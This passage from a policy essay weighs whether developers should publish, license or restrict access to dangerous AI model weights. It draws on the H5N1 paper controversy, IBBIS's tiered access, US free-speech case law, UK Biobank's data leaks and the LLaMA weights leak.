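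People who accept that developers can't control copies of weights disagree about what developers should do. Some think developers should publish the weights, because restrictions mostly burden honest researchers. Others think developers shouldn't give anyone a copy of a dangerous model, even universities with good credentials.

### The two camps

The first camp points to what scientists have gained from open software. Rosetta Commons (2025), a network of laboratories that write protein-design software, told the US government that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face had sped up its field and brought the tools to scientists without training in computing. It also praised websites that run the tools for visitors. These websites don't give visitors the weights, so part of the benefit would remain if developers kept the weights private.

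Supporters of open general-purpose models made a similar case in 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* quotes several of them. EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, argued that with open weights, far more people can work on making models safe than the few researchers at large companies. Databricks, which sells AI software and so has a commercial interest, thought the biggest risks would come from a ban.

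Mark and Scher (2025) belong to the second camp. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, the two propose that developers release the most capable models only when the government can assure the public that the models are safe. This would apply to access through a company's own interface as well as to published weights, so it goes well beyond keeping the weights secret.

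Mark and Scher do use the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for AI research. Under the Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside government. They note that there are no widely reported cases of a terrorist group having a nuclear weapon, but say only that secrecy may have contributed indirectly. As with MCNP, tight control of uranium and plutonium may matter more than secrecy.

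### Objects, records and information

The select-agent rules control who holds a pathogen, but Judd (2026) points out that they do not control who can read its genetic sequence. Patient records are information, but the custodian usually holds the only full set. For example, a rival cannot recreate UK Biobank's records of 500,000 volunteers. Model weights are different because a rival developer can train a model about as capable as one that a company withholds.

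This is a good reason not to copy either set of rules wholesale. But weights differ from other kinds of information, such as laboratory methods. A scientist has to know a method to use it, whereas she can run experiments on a model's weights without ever having the file. The risk of copying is therefore a strong argument against sending out weights under contract, but a much weaker one against keeping them in a secure environment for researchers to use.

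The best-known attempt to restrict dangerous scientific information concerned two papers about bird flu.

### The bird-flu papers

In autumn 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review two papers on how the H5N1 bird-flu virus could start spreading between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. The board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) calls this advice unprecedented.

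The government passed it on as a recommendation, which the journals were free to ignore. Their editors agreed to consider it only if there was a way for flu researchers and health officials to get the missing details. Government officials promised to set one up, open to anyone with suitable credentials and a legitimate need.

When the board met again in late March 2012, officials said they were still looking for a workable system. Export law was one obstacle. American export controls generally exempt research that scientists publish openly, but not details they withhold for security reasons. CTV News reported that these laws would have made it impossible to share the redacted material. The government could therefore let the journals publish the details to everyone, including terrorists, but could not easily let a flu laboratory in Indonesia see them in confidence.

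Flu experts convened by the World Health Organization in February had also concluded that redacting these two papers was impractical. They thought that the many national and international laws involved would make it hard to set up a system quickly, and that health officials needed the findings soon.

According to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials effectively ruled out redaction, so the board had to choose between full publication and none. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. One member told reporters that the board would have preferred to keep to its original advice. Both papers appeared within three months.

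The missing system was only part of the reason. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority also changed its mind about the danger. After clarifications from the scientists, it thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm soon. It expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and it worried that countries where the virus was circulating would resent the United States for withholding them. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could still be misused directly and that surveillance systems were too weak to make much use of the results.

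We can't tell how the majority would have voted if a system had been ready, so the episode is weaker evidence that controlled access is impossible than it might seem. Officials began to design the system only after both papers were finished, when two journals were waiting and scientists in many countries were asking for the details. A developer could avoid that problem by settling the terms of access before it finishes training a model.

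Both sides of the board still wanted a system for sharing sensitive findings. Michael Osterholm, a member who objected to the outcome, complained that the board had only "kicked the can down the road". The board's draft report that November left the design of a system to others, but it did list four signs that a flu finding might need restricted handling:

- The research produces a strain that could do substantial harm.
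- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines and other defences are missing or inadequate.
- Somebody could misuse the finding with little further information and with skills and materials that are easy to get.

The last two apply readily to AI models. They suggest that a developer should consider whether defenders have had time to prepare and how much skill a misuser would still need, as well as what the model can do. The board also suggested that a delay might sometimes be enough, for example until a vaccine was widely available.

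### A restricted appendix held by IBBIS

Thirteen years later, *Science* accepted an arrangement much like the one the board had wanted. In October 2025 it published a study of the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on the website of Eric Horvitz, the study's senior author, the team worked with four such companies to test and improve the software. The published paper leaves out some sensitive data and code, which other scientists can request.

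Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explains the system in the company's *When AI Meets Biology*. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries, through sensitive technical data, to the most hazardous software. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether their research is legitimate and relevant. Before they receive anything, they sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

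IBBIS can also lift restrictions when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS had to close. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and administration indefinitely. Long-term access matters because a scientist may want to check a result long after its authors have moved on to other work.

This is good evidence that scientists can publish a finding while restricting its dangerous parts. The team had a custodian, a committee and funding that the officials of 2012 lacked, and the journal agreed to the terms before publication. Horvitz believes it was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. Some of the people the team consulted had wanted everything published so that the work could be reproduced, while others had urged restraint.

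It is weaker evidence that the system works in practice. Horvitz gives no figures on how many researchers have applied, how many IBBIS has approved or how long they waited. He also doesn't explain how IBBIS deals with the export rules that were such an obstacle in 2012. Approved researchers get the material itself, so IBBIS relies on them to keep their promises, much as NIH does with dbGaP.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security charity, proposes something similar for whole AI tools. It proposes levels of access based on a tool's risk, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways to verify it. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, says one aim is to stop users from removing a model's safety features. This probably means that users could not have the weights of the most powerful models.

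Academics may have little reason to adopt such a scheme. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, argues that it is unlikely to take hold because universities reward scientists for widely used tools and somebody has to pay to host a restricted one. IBBIS's endowment solves the funding problem for one paper, but few laboratories could afford a similar endowment.

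### Weights and the First Amendment

The US First Amendment prevents the government from restricting free speech. It does not stop a developer from keeping its weights private, or a university from promising in a contract not to pass them on. The free speech argument is therefore an objection to licensing, and hardly applies to material transfer agreements or a company's own secure environment.

People who think the Constitution protects weights usually start from cases about software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence because it treated encryption as a weapon. A federal district court and then an appeals court sided with him because programmers use source code (the version that people write and read) to exchange ideas. The appeals court did not extend its ruling to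 object code, the version that a machine runs. It later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

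Whether weights are legally protected depends largely on whether they are more like source code or object code. Both sides compare them to object code. The Abundance Institute, an American think tank that promotes new technology, told NTIA that weights communicate information to a computer, as object code does, and that people who want to publish them have a protected interest in doing so. Mark and Scher use the same comparison to argue that weights are probably not protected, because they instruct a machine and engineers do not discuss them number by number.

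Mark and Scher's view seems more likely to persuade a court. But some scientists study weights directly to find out how a model works, and they share weights so that colleagues can check their findings. A court might see this sharing as academic communication, which is what helped Bernstein.

The two think training algorithms, unlike weights, are probably protected, since people write, read and teach them. If so, the government could restrict a model's weights more easily than a paper explaining how to build the model. But requiring a licence only for the weights might not keep an ability scarce for long, as the rebuilt versions of AlphaFold 3 suggest.

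Even if weights are speech, a licensing law could survive. American courts are most hostile to a "prior restraint", an order that blocks publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Some justices would have allowed such an order only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

In 1979 a judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject. The case shows that a court will sometimes block publication of dangerous information, but that the order is useless once somebody else has published it.

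Mark and Scher expect a law that made AI research secret to face this strict test, and to have trouble passing it without hard evidence of harm. They think a licensing requirement for releasing models would be easier to defend in court. Courts have accepted licensing schemes that affect speech, provided that officials follow clear standards and decide promptly, refused applicants can go to court, and the government must justify each refusal.

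A judge would also ask whether the rule depends on the content of the model's output. If it does not, the government needs to show only that the rule serves an important purpose and is substantially related to that purpose. If a regulator tests whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon, a judge may decide that the rule targets the content of speech. The government would then need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule.

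Mark and Scher think a rule on biological weapons could meet even that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban Americans from training designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Courts have also upheld controls on software based on what it does. One court rejected a "code is speech" defence from an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. That case is similar to the licensing of MCNP.

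Mark and Scher favour restrictions and Vagle is more concerned with protecting speech, but both positions lead to much the same practical advice. A law with clear standards, fast decisions and a right of appeal would be easier to defend whether or not weights count as speech. Mark and Scher worry more about administrative law, because Congress would probably have to pass a new statute before any agency could act, and the agency's usual procedures might be too slow for AI.

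### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting access to a model's weights does little good once anyone can download an equally capable model. Estimates of how soon that happens depend on the measure used. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. These figures may understate the gap, since developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. They are also averages over general ability, and an open model could match a closed one at mathematics while remaining far behind at virology, especially if its developer had filtered biology out of the training data.

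Advocates of open weights argue that, with a lag of a few months, restrictions hinder scientists a lot and benefit the public very little. If a university takes four months to negotiate a contract, the weights may be ordinary by the time they arrive.

A lag of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. Horvitz's team kept its findings confidential while DNA companies improved their screening software, and published them only when the improvements were in wide use. A developer could likewise restrict access to a model that is good at breaking into computers while defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses. This works less well for biological weapons, because a vaccine usually takes much longer than a few months to develop and distribute.

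The second camp can also reply that the lag depends on policy. Open models catch up because companies choose to publish them, and companies would publish fewer if governments required approval first. But one government could not slow publication enough alone. NTIA warned that the risks would persist regardless of US action if other countries able to build such models did not also restrict them, and Chinese companies already publish many of the best open-weight models.

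In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued export controls on closed weights, which it soon abandoned. The controls accounted for this lag by exempting any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one. A future licence could use the same test to end restrictions automatically.

### What the US government advised in 2024, and its position now

President Biden asked for advice on open weights in an executive order of October 2023, and NTIA's report followed in July 2024. The report considered whether the government should restrict the publication of some weights, monitor the risks and prepare to act, or accept and even promote openness.

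NTIA thought restrictions might make it harder for people to misuse models trained on biological data, and might slow hostile countries' progress. But restrictions would also make advanced models harder to examine, slow safety research and perhaps push talent and investment abroad. A badly drawn rule could also miss serious harms. The report was about "dual-use foundation models", which are large and potentially dangerous. People were already using models far too small to fall into that category to make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults.

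NTIA recommended the second approach. It found too little evidence to justify restricting weights at that time, and advised the government to collect evidence, test models against agreed thresholds and keep the option to act later. That was reasonable in 2024, but it depended on the government being able to notice a dangerous model before its developer published it, because nobody can recall published weights.

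The Trump administration has leaned further towards openness. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to encourage open-weight models, partly so that other countries would build on American ones, and let developers decide whether to release their models. As of October 2026, no federal law required a developer to get approval before publishing weights.

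## Do controls hold after a copy has been handed over?

Without a law on publishing weights, an American developer that wants to share them with only some people has to rely on its own conditions. The four positions on sharing weights differ first on whether such conditions still work once the recipient has a copy. People who favour contracts expect most recipients to honour the terms and think the custodian can punish the few who don't, while those who favour secure environments expect a copy to leak sooner or later.

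UK Biobank provides some of the best evidence because it has tried two ways of sharing data on a large scale. It holds health records, genetic data and scans from 500,000 British volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. It gave researchers copies under contract for twelve years, then moved most researchers to a secure platform, and data leaked under both arrangements.

Most of the public evidence comes from a June 2026 report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee. The committee was not fully independent. Its chair also leads UK Biobank's audit committee, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel, one of the executives it interviewed. But it hired an outside risk expert and admitted it could verify little of what the institutions involved had told it.

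### Downloads, then a platform

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012. Staff checked each applicant and her institution, and the institution signed a material transfer agreement. The researcher then downloaded the data to her own computers. The institution promised not to sell the data or pass them on, and to delete them when the project ended, normally after three years.

UK Biobank considered this consistent with the five safes, but two of them were weak. It relied on the security terms in the contract for safe settings and reviewed researchers' published papers for safe outputs.

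The copies also became more useful to anyone who got hold of them. At first, UK Biobank gave researchers specific data to test a particular hypothesis. From about 2016, it also gave out broad datasets for exploratory work. By mid-2024, it had sent data to researchers on more than 4,000 projects.

UK Biobank's genome sequence files were too large to send out, so in September 2021 it opened its Research Analysis Platform, a cloud system where all its researchers could study the sequences without downloading them. They could still download most other data. In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for all its data, and by the end of August it had blocked thousands of existing projects from downloading the files it supplied.

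The block covered only the files that UK Biobank had supplied. Researchers still needed to download their own results, and nobody checked whether a results file contained participants' records. UK Biobank's rules and training forbade taking out the records, but the software let a user copy them into a new file and download it as if it were an analysis.

UK Biobank knew about the gap in output checking. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government not to put family doctors' records on the platform until it could check outputs, and in February 2026 it started looking for a supplier of automated checks. In March the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform ran "seemingly without output checking".

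### Three listings on a Chinese marketplace

On 14 April 2026 somebody who appeared to be a researcher in China emailed UK Biobank anonymously to warn that its data were for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for sales between members of the public. UK Biobank's staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either statistics that anyone could download for free or help with analysis, but three seemed to offer participants' records.

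Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament on 23 April that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers, though it did not include their names, addresses or contact details (Murray 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*).

UK Biobank traced the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals:

- **Second Xiangya Hospital.** Staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots that they matched to the hospital's project. The lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not on the project had used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and offered them for sale.
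- **Tongji Hospital.** A contractor obtained a sample of the data for UK Biobank. The lead researcher said that a temporary employee, also not on the project, had got in through a registered researcher's account.
- **Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and the China-Japan Union Hospital.** A screenshot in the listing showed participant codes from their joint project. The lead researcher obtained the seller's dataset and said it was not theirs. UK Biobank traced that dataset to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the first project's codes got into the listing.

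UK Biobank believes that in all three cases somebody exported the data from the platform rather than using an old download. If so, the listings are poor evidence against contracts in particular. The platform was supposed to keep the data on it, but it lacked the airlock that other trusted research environments use to stop records from leaving.

Better vetting might not have helped at Second Xiangya or Tongji. UK Biobank had approved the account holders, but according to the hospitals, other people used the accounts. The committee does not say whether the account holders lent their logins or somebody took them. Inoue and Viberg Johansson use the incident to argue that custodians should keep overseeing researchers after approving them.

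UK Biobank paid a company to search the internet and the dark web for its data, and the platform's operator checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. Neither alerted UK Biobank to the listings. The committee's outside expert thought that UK Biobank might never have found out without the anonymous email, so there may have been earlier sales that nobody reported.

On 25 April, a second anonymous email accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches data analysis, of using participants' records without permission. UK Biobank could not link the sample it received to a particular project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University.

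### Copies that researchers already had

Closing the platform did nothing about the data that researchers had downloaded before. The committee gives rough figures for these copies:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Institutions that UK Biobank allowed to download data before August 2024 | 1,500 |
| Institutions whose contracts had ended but which had not confirmed deletion | 700 |
| Institutions with exemptions from the 2024 ban on downloads | 200 |
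| Projects still entitled to keep earlier downloads in April 2026 | 1,200 |
| Institutions that took records off the platform against the rules | Unknown |

Some of the 700 may have deleted all their data but ignored the reminders, or may not have replied because the responsible researcher had changed jobs. But UK Biobank has only the word of the institutions that did confirm deletion. Its contract allows it to audit them, and the committee wants it to start doing so, beginning with the riskiest cases.

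Researchers had also put participants' data online by accident. Journals often ask authors to publish the code behind their results so that others can check it. Some researchers uploaded their code to GitHub, the main site for sharing software, without noticing that the folder also contained UK Biobank data.

Geekweek's *Wyciek danych z UK Biobank. Poufne informacje medyczne w sieci*, a Polish summary of a *Guardian* investigation, describes one file with the hospital diagnoses of more than 400,000 people, including the date of each diagnosis and the patient's sex and month of birth. UK Biobank sent GitHub about 80 legal takedown requests between July and December 2025. It said the requests led to the removal of hundreds of repositories (folders of code and data), but some of the material stayed available for a long time in other archives and copies.

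These postings are better evidence about contracts than the Xianyu listings, because the researchers had legitimate copies and did not intend to break the terms. They exposed the data while doing what journals had asked of them. The platform would prevent most such accidents, because researchers publishing code from their own computers would not have the records there to upload.

Weights are easier to protect from this mistake. A large model's files are so big that a researcher would probably notice if she uploaded them with her code, though she might not notice a much smaller adapter file.

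### How much harm followed

UK Biobank's defence is that nobody is known to have been harmed. Alibaba did not believe that anyone had bought data from the three listings. UK Biobank has also shared data with researchers around the world for 14 years and knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without that person's help.

The first claim is weaker than it sounds. Xianyu carries advertisements but doesn't deliver data, and some sellers mentioned a separate online storage service, so Alibaba could have missed a sale made elsewhere. The contractor and the Beijing researcher both obtained participants' records while investigating, so at least some sellers had data to supply.

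The second claim is better supported, because UK Biobank removes a lot of detail before sharing the data. Researchers never receive names, full dates of birth or rare occupations, and by default they get brain scans with the faces blurred. But somebody who identified a neighbour or an employee would have little reason to tell UK Biobank.

To test the risk, *Guardian* journalists searched for a volunteer's record with the volunteer's consent. They found a match using only the month and year of birth and the fact that the volunteer had had a major operation. A relative or colleague might easily know both. One match does not show how often the method would work, and the committee accepts that good evidence on this is lacking. Hallam (2026) reported in *UK*, an article for Deutsche Welle, that Murray acknowledged the charity could not "assure 100%" that nobody was identifiable.

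Most volunteers seem to have accepted the risk, though many may not have read the email. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 people whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Earlier press coverage of Chinese researchers' access to the data had led to 166 withdrawals.

UK Biobank's data have supported thousands of projects with little known harm, which is a strong argument for relying on contracts to protect health data. The argument is much weaker for a dangerous model, because de-identification limits the damage from a stolen health dataset, while a thief who has the weights can use all of the model's abilities.

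### Rebuilding the platform

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and hoped to reopen it in early May. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that the original plan was to limit the size of the files users could take out and to monitor exports every day. A size limit would have made it harder to remove the whole dataset, but would have done little to stop someone from taking the records of a few hundred people with a rare disease.

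UK Biobank later decided to keep the platform closed until it could check outputs. It had to notify 28,582 researchers of the closure, and it estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It therefore plans to use software, with some AI, to sort the files and reduce the need for human review. The system was first announced for around the end of 2026, but the expected date in an annex to the committee's report is the second quarter of 2027.

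An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, called the ban on downloading participants' records the most important change because it removes a "structural vulnerability that was built on trust". The committee said that with output checks in place, an incident like this should no longer be possible. That seems too confident, because a checker can miss something and a dishonest researcher could still hide records inside a trained model.

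Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, then announced a phased reopening from September. Collins (2026) explained in *UKB-RAP* that researchers would at first be unable to take out any results. Later in the year a small team would start checking files by hand. Only researchers and institutions that had completed their training, filed their annual reports and deleted the data from finished projects would get back in. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that outside experts had to be satisfied that the platform was secure, and that the public bodies that supply health records had to agree.

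The platform had not reopened by the end of September. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed that it met its requirements. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report from 13 November, said that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December about a "staged reopening", but gives no date for the reopening.

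UK Biobank's research platform will have stricter controls when it reopens. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* lists mandatory two-factor authentication, automatic logout after 15 minutes of inactivity and limits on transferring data. These should make a stolen password harder to use, but they would do less to stop a researcher from deliberately sharing her account with a colleague, since she could also share the login code.

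A secure environment for weights would be easier to run in one respect, because it would probably have far fewer users at first and a few staff could check their results by hand.

### LLaMA

Meta's first LLaMA models are the closest precedent for sending weights to approved researchers. Meta announced the language models on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. It published a paper about them but gave out the weights case by case. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and companies could apply through a form, and had to accept a licence limited to non-commercial research.

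About a week later, somebody posted a public BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a file with BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies or download tools, but the weights continued to circulate. Within days, hobbyists had the smallest model running on laptops.

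Meta kept giving the weights to approved applicants and has never publicly named the person who leaked them. In June 2023 two American senators wrote to Meta criticising how it had released the models. The next month Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses.

The LLaMA leak probably did little serious harm because the models were not very dangerous, and it let many people outside the approved group study and improve them. If a model that could help someone make a biological weapon had leaked, neither Meta nor the government would have had a good way to undo the leak.

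### Tracing, recall and sanctions

UK Biobank can trace copied data to the project it came from because it gives participants different codes in different projects. A screenshot showing a few codes can be enough. Within three days of the anonymous email, it had written to three institutions. But the codes don't show who exported the data, so UK Biobank had to rely on the hospitals to find out. It also couldn't start tracing the data until somebody told it where to look.

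A developer could try something similar with weights by changing the last few digits of some parameters in each recipient's copy. This should barely affect the model's answers, though researchers who needed identical files to reproduce a result might object. Two recipients could also compare their copies, find the differences and remove them, so the method would work better against a careless recipient than a determined thief.

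Recall worked only where a company or public authority could remove the copy. Alibaba took down the Xianyu listings within about a day of the British government's request and began searching automatically for new ones. GitHub removed repositories but could not delete the copies on other sites. Nobody could recall LLaMA's weights once people were passing them to each other. UK Biobank cannot inspect every laptop, so it has to ask researchers to certify that they have deleted the data. The select-agent rules are stronger here because they require inventories, though laboratories still sometimes lose track of vials.

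UK Biobank could punish the institutions more easily than the individuals. It banned the four hospitals to which it had first traced the three listings, and began closing the other projects at Tongji and Second Xiangya. Murray told MPs that it had also suspended Yale over a data breach. But the postgraduate and the temporary employee were not registered users, so they had no access of their own to lose. The penalties instead affected their hospitals and colleagues who had done nothing wrong. The Information Commissioner's criminal investigators are also considering whether somebody broke data protection law, although a British prosecutor would have trouble bringing a suspect in China to court.

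The ban on returning to the platform may be the more useful sanction. Researchers want access to UK Biobank's data for years, so the charity can require them to confirm deletion before it lets them back in. According to SC Media, Collins said that most had complied but some remained barred because they had not removed participants' data from their private code repositories. Meta had much less to withhold, because researchers who had the LLaMA weights could keep using them without anything else from the company.

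All these remedies come after a leak, so a developer with a dangerous model has to consider how likely a leak is. That depends heavily on the number of holders. If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year among n holders is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 2% for 20 holders and 78% for 1,500, the number of institutions that UK Biobank allowed to download its data.

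The 0.1% figure is invented and may be too low for weights. Few people want to buy de-identified medical records, but many wanted to try LLaMA, and its weights leaked in about a week. A developer that sent a sought-after model to even 20 universities could face a risk much higher than 2% a year.

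## What restricted access does to replication, and who is left out

A developer can make a leak less likely by sending its weights to fewer people, but then fewer people can check its claims about the model. People who favour contracts want many teams to have a copy of the weights and test the model however they like. Those who favour licences or secure environments think a few approved teams can do the checking. Those who would publish the weights doubt that a few teams can, partly because they expect approval to go to teams with money and good connections.

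Economists and policy researchers have measured how restrictions affected several fields. Their studies mostly count papers and citations, which show how much scientists used restricted material but are a poorer guide to how many mistakes went uncorrected because nobody else could examine the material.

### The toxin that doctors supposedly could not treat

Botulinum toxin is a nerve poison made by bacteria. Doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, which bind to the toxin in the blood. By 2013 scientists recognised seven types of the toxin, A to G, and told them apart mainly by which antitoxin worked.

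In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth type of botulinum toxin, made by bacteria taken from a baby with botulism. None of the standard antitoxins neutralised the toxin when the team tested it in mice, so they called it type H.

Journals normally expect such a paper to include the gene's sequence. Arnon's team withheld it after consulting federal officials, because someone might have used it to make a poison that doctors could not treat. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to publish the paper without it.

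In 2015 a CDC-led group reported from its own tests that the toxin was a hybrid, resembling type A in some parts and type F in others. Existing type A antitoxins, including those in products doctors were already using, neutralised it completely.

Arnon's team withheld the sequence because it believed in 2013 that no antitoxin worked. That was a good reason to be careful, but it was also the claim that most needed an outside check. Without the sequence, other scientists could not make the protein and test it themselves. They instead needed the bacteria and a laboratory that could lawfully work with botulinum toxin. For well over a year, health officials had to plan for a toxin that was thought to have no treatment.

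An AI developer could end up in the same position if it withholds a model because its own tests suggest that the model could help somebody build a weapon. Outsiders cannot easily check those tests. In the botulinum case, one or two suitable laboratories could have repeated the antitoxin test without the sequence becoming public. The case suggests that an AI developer should have outsiders check the danger before it invites them to study anything else.

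### When scientists refuse each other's requests

Most restrictions in biology arise when a scientist asks a paper's author for the cells or antibodies behind it and the author refuses or never replies, not from concerns about weapons.

Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2007, *Where Excludability Matters*) surveyed American biomedical researchers by post in autumn 2004. They received 414 replies from a random sample of researchers in universities, hospitals, and government and non-profit laboratories, a response rate of 40%. About three-quarters of the respondents had requested a research material from someone in the previous two years.

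Among respondents, 19% said their most recent request had failed. The figure for genomics researchers was 18%, compared with about 10% in another team's survey of the late 1990s. Each year, roughly one researcher in 14 abandoned a project because another academic would not supply what they had requested, and about one in six had a project held up for more than a month by slow deliveries.

Contracts caused less trouble than refusals. Only 42% of requests involved a material transfer agreement, and 11% led to negotiations of more than a month. Requests with an agreement were slightly more likely to succeed, perhaps because a supplier who sends a contract has usually decided to ship the material. Patents mattered even less. Of 381 researchers, 32 thought they had used somebody else's patented knowledge, and none had dropped a line of research because of a patent.

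The survey team also found that researchers were less likely to get a material if many laboratories were competing on the same problem, or if the material was itself a drug. Scientists turned down more requests if they had tried to commercialise their work, had more publications, or received many requests relative to their budget. When asked why they had refused, they mostly mentioned cost, effort and protecting their ability to publish, and few mentioned making money.

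These are correlations, so they don't prove that competition makes scientists refuse. The refusal rate is also uncertain, because suppliers reported only about half as many refusals as requesters did. Walsh and colleagues drew their academic sample only from the 70 institutions that received the most NIH funding. Scientists at small colleges have less to offer in return and may be refused more often. The survey also didn't separate requests to check a result from requests to build on it.

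For AI, who is refused matters more than the exact refusal rate. If developers decide on requests for weights case by case, the survey suggests that they would refuse rivals most often, and rivals are among the people best able to find a mistake.

### When access became easier

Two studies looked at materials that became easier to get for reasons that had little to do with the research, so they are stronger evidence of what easier access causes.

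*Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011) examines the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), the repository that shipped plague bacteria to Larry Wayne Harris. The ATCC sometimes took over materials from less accessible collections. Furman and Stern compared 108 papers whose materials had moved to the ATCC with 108 similar papers whose materials had not. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that citations of the first group rose by 57% to 135% after the move. Citations rose by 116% for papers in lesser-known journals and by 70% for those in leading journals.

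Scientists tend to deposit their most important materials, and papers about important materials attract citations anyway, so a simpler comparison would have misled Furman and Stern. They found some of this selection, but also a separate effect of the repository on citations, and this effect grew over time.

One explanation is that scientists trust a paper more when they can obtain its materials and test them. They have reason to test them, because from the 1960s to the 1990s dozens of supposedly different cell lines turned out to be contaminated with HeLa cells, which all descend from one American cancer patient. Laboratories that thought they were studying several cancers were therefore studying one. However, a citation doesn't prove that anyone ordered the material, and the study did not count how many results later proved wrong.

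The second study, *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016), used a change in the terms on which academics could work with certain genetically engineered mice. DuPont held patents on two methods of making them, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics had needed expensive licences and had to report to the company every year. In 1998 and 1999 NIH reached agreements with DuPont that let academics fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee instead. The agreements did not cover mice made by the "knock-out" method, so those mice could serve as a comparison.

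*Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (American Economic Association, 2016) linked 2,171 mice to the papers that first described them and tracked later citations. After the agreements, papers on Cre-lox and Onco mice drew more citations from scientists and institutions that had not used those mice before, and these newcomers accounted for most of the new citations. The later papers also carried more subject keywords not previously attached to that mouse, which suggests research was moving in new directions. Laboratories did not create fewer new mice of these kinds, although weaker patent rights might have discouraged them.

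This result and the 2004 survey, in which patents stopped nobody, can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The survey covered people already working in the field, while the mouse study could detect people entering it. A researcher who never starts work on a mouse because the licence costs too much does not report that a patent blocked her project.

The mouse agreements removed the high fees and the annual reports at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. Scientists may also have become more interested in Cre-lox mice in those years for scientific reasons, and the comparison with knock-out mice would not fully control for that. Still, the finding is a concern for any scheme that makes applicants pay for their own security checks or justify a project in detail. An established team with a good record can manage that, but someone who only wants to try an odd idea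 for a week probably won't bother.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

The American laws of 2001 and 2002 are the best test of what licensing does to science, because they changed the rules for an entire field at once. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examines the published literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the change. It uses *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws did not cover, as a comparison.

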